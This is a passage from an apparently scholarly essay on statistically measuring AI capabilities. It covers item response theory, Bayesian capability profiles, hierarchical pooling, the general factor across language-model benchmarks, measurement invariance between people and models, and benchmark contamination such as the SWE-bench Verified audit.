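Larger IRT models include properties of the questions besides difficulty. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination, a number that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. With a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 1, failing the task of difficulty −2 favours the lower ability by 2.3 to 1 instead of 6.6 to 1. The three-parameter model adds a chance of guessing correctly. If the hard task is a multiple-choice question that everyone has at least a one-in-four chance of passing, passing it favours the higher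 ability by only 1.6 to 1, while the weight of failing it stays the same. The choice of model therefore affects the weight of a result even when evaluators agree on the difficulties.

### When the order of difficulty fails

All these calculations assume that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for the system as for whoever set the scale. Suppose a system passes the task of difficulty 3 and fails the task of difficulty −2. In the Rasch model, the two results almost cancel and favour the lower ability by 1.2 to 1. The factor would be the same if the system had passed the easy task and failed the hard one, because the model's estimate of ability depends only on the number of correct answers.

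But the odd pattern had a probability of only about 0.005 under either ability. A third hypothesis is that the order of difficulty doesn't hold for this system and that it has a 50% chance of passing each task. Under this hypothesis the pattern has a probability of 0.25, about 48 times the average for the other two. An observer who gave the third hypothesis a prior probability of 0.1 should now raise it to about 0.84. The observer has learned little from the failure on the easy task about how able the system is, and much more about whether the scale suits it.

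There is evidence that the difficulty of a question shifts between test-takers and conditions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, in several languages. Compared with the English version, 21% of the questions in Spanish and nearly 27% in Japanese had a statistically significant shift in difficulty. The shift averaged 1.1 points in Spanish and 1.4 points in Japanese.

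*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers with those of a language model answering as a series of invented personas. Relative to the other items, two items about scanning for malware were 1.8 points harder for the model than for people. This is only indirect evidence about capability, because the model was answering as personas rather than attempting tasks. But a shift of that size would matter. If a task had a difficulty of −2 for people and −0.2 for an AI system, failing it would favour the lower ability by 4.5 to 1 instead of 6.6 to 1.

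Researchers can handle such shifts by assuming they don't occur or by adding terms for them to the model. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compares language models' access to cultural knowledge in different languages, assumes that a multiple-choice question is equally difficult in every language. Its model estimates a separate ability for each system in each language. The assumption is convenient because difficulty cancels in comparisons between two languages. But if translation makes a question one point harder, the model will treat a system's ability in that language as one point lower on that question. The MMLU results give some reason to doubt the assumption, at least for that benchmark.

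*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) instead drops the assumption that questions have a single order of difficulty. It adds a map on which every language model and every question has a position, and the distance between them affects the model's chance of success. Two models with the same overall ability can therefore do well on different questions. This approach requires estimating many more quantities.

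Some widely cited figures also depend on a human scale of difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, reports one such figure, the *time horizon*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. METR fits a logistic curve, the same shape as the Rasch curve, to a system's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

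*How to game the METR plot* shows how the curve can affect the horizon estimate. In March 2025, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes, though the system succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours. It failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, and these failures lowered the whole curve. This effect is reasonable if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how difficult it is for the system. If the longer tasks were difficult for some unrelated reason, failures on them should count for less in estimating performance on the shorter ones.

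### Working out why a system failed

Most real tasks need several abilities, so even a reliable order of difficulty may not reveal which ability a system lacked when it failed. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI agent in a simulated three-dimensional arena that must find a reward hidden behind a wall. To succeed, the agent must behave as though the reward still exists (object permanence), remember which wall it is behind, and navigate to it. If the agent fails, it could lack any of the three abilities. But if it succeeds at other tasks that need memory and navigation, a lack of object permanence becomes the likely explanation.

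A hypothetical example shows how much the other tasks help. Suppose the agent has each of the three abilities with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It finds the reward with probability 0.95 if it has all three and 0.05 otherwise. A failure by itself lowers the probability that the agent has object permanence from 0.5 to 0.43. If we know the agent has the other two abilities, the same failure lowers it to 0.05.

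Treating the three abilities as independent is itself an assumption about generality. An observer who believed that agents have either all three abilities or none would go from 0.5 to 0.05 after the first failure, without seeing any other task. The successes on the memory and navigation tasks would then contradict this observer's belief.

Burden and colleagues express such reasoning in a *measurement layout*, a network that connects the demands of each task, such as the distance and size of the reward, to the agent's capabilities, its biases and a level of random noise. Formulas called linking functions connect the parts. If a task needs two abilities, the layout multiplies the chances of success when one can't make up for the other and adds their contributions when it can. The capabilities start with uninformative priors, which spread probability widely over the possible values. A computer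 then infers a posterior for each capability from the results and uses these to make predictions for new tasks.

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents that had entered the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in the simulated arena. The layout had two capabilities, navigation and vision, with a bias towards left or right and a noise level. The method used results from 69 tasks to produce a profile for each agent. One agent with 54% accuracy did worse as rewards became smaller and further away, and its profile showed middling abilities and moderate noise. Another, with 36% accuracy, followed no such pattern, and its profile showed lower abilities and more noise. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the profiles predicted results on a held-back fifth of the tasks better than average accuracy did.

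Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so good predictions couldn't show that the profiles were right. For a second test, one team of authors simulated 30 agents with known abilities on an object permanence test, and another team tried to recover the abilities without knowing how the agents worked. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and did especially well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness.

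The layout couldn't detect "fraudsters", agents that used tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also gave wrong results for an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. Because the layout had no term for the type of task, it attributed the agent's failures in other tasks to a lack of object permanence and trouble with platforms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents that the first team had built only from features in the layout. Bayesian inference can choose only among the explanations that a model's designers included.

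### Scales that don't depend on other systems

Triangulation doesn't require researchers to choose which population sets the mean. Burden and colleagues point out that in ordinary item response theory, a system's estimated ability can change when researchers add other systems to the data. That is tolerable for people, whose population changes slowly, but much less so for AI. Triangulation instead uses a measurement layout, which estimates ability from one system's results and the demands of the tasks. The drawback is that experts must analyse every task.

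Zhou and colleagues tried to make this practical for language models. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual a question is. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. In a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

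A language model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, and fit a curve to the success rate at each level. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 62% on the questions for natural science knowledge, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If the test included many copies of the hardest questions, the score would fall below 40% but the ability would remain 4.3, so the 4.3 is an estimate of capability. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same work, reports that one model can score above 90% on a less demanding reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

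Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They measured how well each program predicted this with AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word-based features |
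|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks held out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks held out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where we most need a prediction. They were also better calibrated there, meaning their predicted chances of success were closer to the actual success rates. The decline from 0.84 to 0.75 is still considerable, and it was largest for reasoning models, with OpenAI's o1 falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but in the 2025 preprint, 0.88 and 0.87 are these models' AUROCs on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

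This approach allows a system to be high on one scale and low on another, so it doesn't assume that abilities go together. It does assume that a demand level means much the same thing wherever it occurs, so that level 4 reasoning in a law question resembles level 4 reasoning in a puzzle. Results on new benchmarks partly support that assumption. But the questions were nearly all text, with few at the highest levels and hardly any that needed social interaction, so they provide little evidence about advising clients.

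### One set of answers, several theories

Evaluators can draw different conclusions from the same answers. Jo and Wilson ran seven small open language models on eight tasks and analysed the results under four theories of capability. One theory equated capability with average accuracy, and another was item response theory (IRT). The models generally ranked similarly under these two theories, but the gaps between them differed in size. One model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability under IRT was lower on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier.

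The other two theories divided capability into separate skills. Under the first, a model that did badly at recommending films had to be weak in social reasoning, because the theory offered no other explanation. The second included a skill for world knowledge and attributed many of the errors to it, so the same answers produced a much higher score for social reasoning. Jo and Wilson chose the skills to demonstrate the method and don't claim that either structure is correct.

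Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish an "evaluation card" explaining what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which conditions varied, and whether the conclusion holds under other plausible theories. They consider the objection that developers use benchmarks as quick engineering tools and don't need a theory for that. They accept this use but reply that it still involves assumptions about which variation matters. Their reply is strongest when someone uses the score to support a larger claim. A developer who only wants to know whether today's version beats yesterday's on the same questions doesn't need a theory of social reasoning.

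### Partial pooling

Evaluators often have plenty of results on some tasks and few on others. Suppose a system averages 70% across a range of legal tasks but gets only 4 out of 10 on a new one, drafting contracts. An evaluator who ignores the other tasks would estimate its success rate on contracts at 40%. An evaluator who assumes the rate is the same on every task would estimate about 70%. *Partial pooling* gives an estimate in between, which is closer to 70% the more general the evaluator assumes the system's ability to be.

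A common way to calculate it treats the other tasks as $k$ imaginary questions with a 70% success rate. The estimate for contracts is then

$$\frac{0.7k + 4}{k + 10}$$

If the system's success rates vary little from task to task, $k$ is large. With $k = 40$, the rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points and the estimate is 64%. With $k = 2$, the standard deviation is about 26 points and the estimate is 45%. More data brings the two estimates closer together. If the system got 40 out of 100 on contracts, they would be 49% and 41%.

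A *hierarchical model* starts from a prior and estimates $k$ from how much the success rates differ between tasks, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it outright. Hierarchical models suit AI tests, which often have several levels, such as repeated attempts within questions and questions within benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting them.

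Pooling helps most when one task has few questions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates two language models of different ability on three tasks, one of them short. Ordinary resampling of the results fails to detect the difference in ability because the short task adds so much noise. A hierarchical model reduces the influence of that noise.

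*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the data's hierarchical structure give biased estimates. On a benchmark for AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the data regime than estimates from a method that resamples whole groups of results. But stability alone doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, since one that depended entirely on its prior would be perfectly stable.

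Pooling can also mislead, because it pulls an unusual result towards the average on the assumption that the task resembles the others. If the new task were interviewing a distressed client, 4 out of 10 might be a good estimate, and a score of 70% on written questions would be a poor reason to raise it.

Sometimes the data can't support a comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a hierarchical model to a leaderboard of nine benchmarks, on which AI models run with different scaffolds, the software that lets them use tools. If two groups of results have no AI model, scaffold or benchmark in common, a hierarchical model can still compare them, but the comparison comes from the prior. Adding questions to the same benchmarks won't fix that, nor will it average out differences between benchmarks, which requires more benchmarks.

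Analysts can check whether pooling is justified. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a five-task trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The analysts fitted one model that treated the tasks separately and another that partially pooled them. They compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, and chose the partially pooled model. With only five tasks, such a comparison provides little evidence about a sixth task of a different kind.

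### Changing the prior

Repeating the calculation with other reasonable priors shows how far a conclusion depends on the prior and at what point it changes. For the test-taker who scored 2 on both A and B, even odds on a correlation of 0.8 or 0 give a posterior of 0.91 for 0.8. If the prior for 0.8 is 0.1, the posterior is 0.52, and if the prior is 0.02, the posterior is 0.17. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore more probable than 0 for anyone who gave it a prior above about 0.09. For scores of 2 and −1 on noisy tests, a correlation of 0 is more probable for anyone who gave 0.8 a prior below 0.97.

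The ratio also depends on which hypotheses are compared. The figure of 10 to 1 for two high scores compares a correlation of 0.8 with a correlation of 0. Comparing 0.3 with 0 lowers it to 2.6 to 1, so a person who considers 0.8 absurd for AI systems has much less reason to be impressed by the two scores.

Technical settings can contain hidden priors. Regularisation, for example, often acts as a prior by penalising extreme values when a computer fits a curve. METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that correcting a mistake in the regularisation lowered the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR also fitted alternative models to see how much its other choices mattered.

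Results depend more on the prior when data are scarce. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time horizons, warns that a more elaborate model with one data point per task would give "very prior-driven" results, and thinks this is already true of 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which systems succeed four times out of five. Trying other priors will reveal this dependence, but only more data can reduce it. Estimating the correlation between abilities requires scores from many AI systems on different kinds of tests.

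## Whether AI systems' abilities rise and fall together

In more than a century of testing, people's scores on different kinds of mental tests have nearly always correlated positively. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single dimension, the first *principal component*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in a set of mental tests. This component is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people.

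These percentages imply a typical size for the correlations. If every pair among $K$ tests correlates at $r$, the first component accounts for a share of the variance equal to

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

With ten tests, a share of 40% corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 and a share of 60% to one of 0.56. If the ten tests were unrelated, the share would be 10%.

The general factor, g, is also stable. When psychologists build sets of tests independently, the resulting general factors correlate above 0.95. The general factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

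Psychologists who think g has one cause disagree about what it is. According to Krakauer, Spearman thought of it as "mental energy" and Arthur Jensen as something like processing speed. Other psychologists follow Thomson in explaining the positive correlations by overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other grow, which would also produce positive correlations without a single cause. For instance, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

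### The same analysis for language models

Researchers can do the same analysis for AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023) were the first to do so, with only 29 models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used *factor analysis*, which resembles finding principal components but sets aside the part of each score that no other test shares. They found three factors and named them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the analysis fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, which Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models.

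Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. They tried to group the benchmarks by abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. That grouping didn't fit the scores acceptably, but one with a general factor behind every benchmark and a smaller factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge did. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the general factor was better described as "achievement" than as "intelligence", because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems.

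Ruan and colleagues (2024) calculated principal components from seven benchmarks and used them to predict scores on more complex tasks. They fitted the predictions only to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. Kearns reports that this worked better than predicting from model size or the amount of computation used in training, so a general dimension can be useful even if nobody knows its cause.

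More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models and again found a single factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance the largest dimension explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | about 30 | Factor analysis | 33% (of the variance the tests share) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with groups chosen in advance | 66% |
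| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Principal components | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

Most of these shares are higher than the human 40 to 60%, but they depend on which tests are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained only about half the variance in its data. Epoch's benchmarks included tests of video understanding and computer use, whereas Krakauer's five covered only general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Factor analysis can't find a dimension that none of the tests measure. Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić and Gignac found one, a conflict that the *ADELE technical blog* attributes to inadequate sets of tests. The blog adds that psychologists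 needed decades to assemble tests covering most of human intelligence, and that AI may need different tests.

Scores on some pairs of tests are barely correlated. In Krakauer's data, HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, though few models had scores on both. Dhar and colleagues found that models that did better on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, didn't necessarily get higher ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer.

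### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Because 58% of the possible scores were missing, his main analysis uses only the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

Differences in release date push the correlations up, as in the earlier example of old and new systems. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance on each benchmark. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores over time and analysed each model's distance above or below it. All ten correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A model that was better at mathematics than its release date predicted was therefore usually better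 at the other tasks too.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released over the next six months. Krakauer thinks the decline reflects developers' increasing specialisation. On four of the benchmarks, the share fell to 64% after September 2024, but he had only four models from that period.

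These samples are too small to provide strong evidence of a trend. With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.98 under the usual assumptions. Models' scores also differ less as they approach full marks on a benchmark, which can weaken the correlations even if the abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer compared his components with those from randomly shuffled data and found only one significant factor in each of the two seven-model periods.

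He also argues that models improve at some tasks partly at the expense of others, but the correlations he cites are not evidence of such a trade-off. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. The subtraction itself makes the correlations negative, because the first component was almost an equally weighted total and each model's five remainders must therefore add up to roughly zero. If the remainders were only random noise of equal size, the average correlation would be −1/(5−1) = −0.25, almost the same as the average he found.

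There is better evidence that some benchmarks form groups. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. These correlations suggest narrower factors for difficult reasoning and routine execution, similar to the specialised abilities below g in people. The evidence is tentative because it covers only 19 models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

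The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on the general dimension to rank models. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which applies the two-parameter model from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model should go from 39% to 59% as its capability rises from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it should go from 25% to 72%.

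Epoch estimates all these quantities together by Bayesian inference. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. Since the data determine only relative positions, Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI's index assumes that two models with the same capability have the same expected score on every benchmark. It assigns each model a capability score whether or not that assumption holds. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Developers can also raise a model's score by optimising for particular benchmarks.

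Epoch's principal component analysis suggests that the presupposition is a good approximation. The scores the index predicts match the actual ones well. The analysis also found a second component, which Epoch calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest on it. These models did better than expected at *agentic* tasks, which involve carrying out a series of actions, and worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant. But if it is real, several good agentic results for a Claude model partly repeat the same information. The index formula treats them as independent, so it would overstate how precisely they measure the model's general capability.

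OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces OpenAI's figures, in which Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable scored 65.0%. If a single capability determined both results and there were no noise, the two models would rank in the same order on the exam as on the index.

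The gap is fairly small. It would correspond to a difference of about 4 index points on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, and less than 2 on one as steep as ARC-AGI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 index points apart. Abilities can therefore be uneven enough to change which of two leading models is better at a task, even though a single number still describes most of the difference between older and newer models.

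When models are this close, the choice of tests can also change their overall ranking. According to noze, Fable 5.1 led Astra 65.7 to 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. After revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 9 that the two models were tied.

### What could produce the correlations

Differences in model size may explain the correlations. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, and models differ in size far more than people's brains do. Kearns analysed models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, and found an average rank correlation of 0.64. Removing the part of each score that size predicted lowered the average to 0.48. If we treat these as ordinary correlations between two normally distributed abilities, a model two standard deviations above average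 on one task has about a 95% chance of being above average on another. Among models of the same size, the chance is about 86%.

Kearns also argues that the dominant general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. When Kearns added model size and an S-shaped relationship between capability and score, two large factors explained 41% and 36%. But adding the S-shaped relationship alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so it seems to have split the factor, rather than the adjustment for size.

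Whether researchers should adjust for size depends on their aim. If adding parameters improves a model at everything, size is part of the explanation for its general ability. Adjusting for size is useful for choosing between two models of similar size, but it would be a mistake for predicting how a much larger model will perform. However, size accounted for only about 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

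Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises these correlations.

Including related models makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Of Krakauer's 39 models, 29 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Suppose, for illustration, that Ilić and Gignac's 591 models belonged to families of ten, and that differences between families accounted for 80% of the variance in scores. For estimating an average score, the 591 models would provide as much information as 591/(1 + 9 × 0.8) = 72 independent ones. Estimates of correlations would also be less certain than if all 591 models were independent.

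The correlations might also arise because developers work on many abilities at once. Epoch contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which developers must improve each ability separately but improve them all because customers want them. Suppose that coding and mathematics require entirely separate work and that each developer splits its spending equally between them. If differences in spending between developers cause three times as much variance in each ability as luck does, the two abilities will correlate at 0.75, close to Epoch's median, even though nothing inside the models connects them.

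A general factor across models doesn't show that any one model has a general mechanism. To test for one, researchers could train a model only on coding and see whether it also improves at unrelated tasks. If each task needed separate training, that would favour the contingent explanation. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for this explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

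Epoch also suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that couldn't have leaked into the training data, correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks would be unusual for a model.

Krakauer tries to infer the mechanism from the correlations themselves, reasoning that if the same benchmarks stay grouped as models change, the groups probably reflect how the models work. After he subtracted the first component from four benchmarks, four of the six pairs correlated with the same sign in both periods. But this agreement is weak evidence, because all four correlations were negative and the subtraction makes most pairs negative anyway.

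### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and AI

Even if AI abilities correlate as strongly as human ones, a person and a model with the same score may not have the same ability. To compare them directly, evaluators need *measurement invariance*. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where $x$ is the score, $w$ is the trait that the test should measure, $v$ is the group the test-taker belongs to, and $F$ gives the distribution of scores. In other words, once we know someone's ability, knowing whether they are a person or an AI system should tell us nothing more about their likely score.

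Suppose that a person's expected score on a test is 50 + 10 × ability, while a model's is 65 + 5 × ability. A score of 70 indicates an ability of 2 in a person but only 1 in a model. An extra ten points represents one more unit of ability in a person and two more in a model. An evaluator who used the human formula for both would overestimate the model's ability at 70 and, if it later scored 80, underestimate its improvement.

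*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker condition, *metric invariance*, under which a given difference in ability produces the same difference in score in both groups. Evaluators can then compare the size of differences between people with the size of differences between models, but not a person's level with a model's, because one group might still score higher at the same ability.

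Personality tests often fail these conditions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with statements even when they pointed in opposite directions, and their answers didn't show the five-trait structure found in people. The usual consistency check could still give good results, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

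The same questionnaire item can reflect a trait more strongly in one AI model than in another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four models that answered as simulated people. For each pair of models, this difference was significant for between 16 and 22 of the 44 items.

Scores on attitude tests may also fail to predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and in some cases models with higher scores showed less of the corresponding behaviour.

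These results don't settle whether ability tests have the same problem, because models describe themselves in a personality test but solve problems in an ability test. The evidence on ability tests is mostly about which questions are difficult. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), language models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. A model that found every question easier than people do could be more able. But if it finds some questions easier and others harder than people of the same overall ability do, the test isn't invariant.

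Ilić and Gignac couldn't fit human categories of ability to their data, which is another reason for doubt. However, they analysed AI benchmarks, and the problem may have been how they assigned those benchmarks to categories. A direct test would be to give the same questions to large samples of people and models, then check whether each question had the same difficulty and the same relationship to ability in both groups. If it didn't, the models might still have the ability, but evaluators couldn't measure it on the human scale.

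## What a success shows

If a test works differently for people and AI systems, a system may do well on it without the ability the test was designed to measure. A success is therefore evidence of that ability only to the extent that the system would have been unlikely to succeed without it. The most common alternative explanations are that the system saw the questions in training, that the questions contain a shortcut, that the developer trained the system narrowly for the test, or that tools or people did part of the work.

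### Weighing the rivals

Let C be the hypothesis that the system has the capability. Systems without it can pass for different reasons, so their overall chance of passing is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } C) = \sum_i P(R_i \mid \text{not } C)\; P(\text{pass} \mid R_i, \text{not } C)$$

Each $R_i$ is either one rival explanation or the case where none applies. In the invented example below, a capable system passes with probability 0.9, and each incapable system has at most one unfair advantage. When evaluators control for an advantage, incapable systems that relied on it pass with probability 0.05, while capable systems still pass with probability 0.9.

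| Advantage | Share of incapable systems | Chance of passing with it | Bayes factor of a pass after controlling for it and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | 30% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Shortcuts | 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Narrow training | 20% | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Help | 10% | 0.9 | 18 |
| None | 20% | 0.05 | |

With no controls, the Bayes factor is only 1.3. Leaks are the most common advantage, but using fresh questions alone raises the Bayes factor only to 2.1, because incapable systems with other advantages still pass. Help is the rarest advantage, but it accounts for two thirds of the false passes that remain once the other advantages are controlled for. Controlling for help as well nearly triples the Bayes factor.

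A rival explanation for a success, such as memorisation, can also be true of a capable system. If a system that has memorised the answers passes with probability 0.95 whether or not it is capable, its pass has a Bayes factor of 1. An observer who learns that the system had memorised the answers should therefore return to the probability of capability they held before the test, not go below it.

### Leaked questions

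*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. Evaluators can test for it by writing new questions after the model's training cutoff or by changing the details of old ones. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. If the two sets were equally hard, much of the higher score came from exposure to the published questions.

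SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, suffered from leaks and faulty marking. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before programmers fixed it. The model's fix must then pass hidden tests. The original fixes are public because the projects are open source.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to find out what they had memorized of the benchmark. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

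Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it had left out.

These faults can turn a success into evidence of a leak. One problem's tests needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the problem and mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter. Suppose a good programmer who had never seen the fix would pass such a test with probability 0.02, and a system that remembered it would pass with probability 0.6. A pass would then be 30 times as likely from the system that remembered the fix, so it would be hardly any evidence of programming skill.

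GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Over the six months before the audit, the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 problems. Leaks could explain a gain of that size, but OpenAI didn't show that they did, and it gave no estimate of how many of the 500 problems each model had seen. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed". The audit makes a high score weak evidence that a model can fix unfamiliar bugs, but it doesn't show that the models can't fix them.

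### Shortcuts in the questions

A test-taker can also get the right answers in a way the examiner didn't intend. Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. Hans was a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and in 1904 an official investigation judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learnt to stop tapping when people's expressions changed.

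When the questioner knew the answer, a horse that could do arithmetic and one that read faces would have tapped the same number, so a right answer had a Bayes factor of about 1. Pfungst separated the two explanations by using questioners who did not know the answer. Suppose that in this test a horse that could do arithmetic would be right 90% of the time and a face-reader 10%. Each right answer would then favour arithmetic by 9 to 1, and each wrong answer would favour face-reading by the same ratio.

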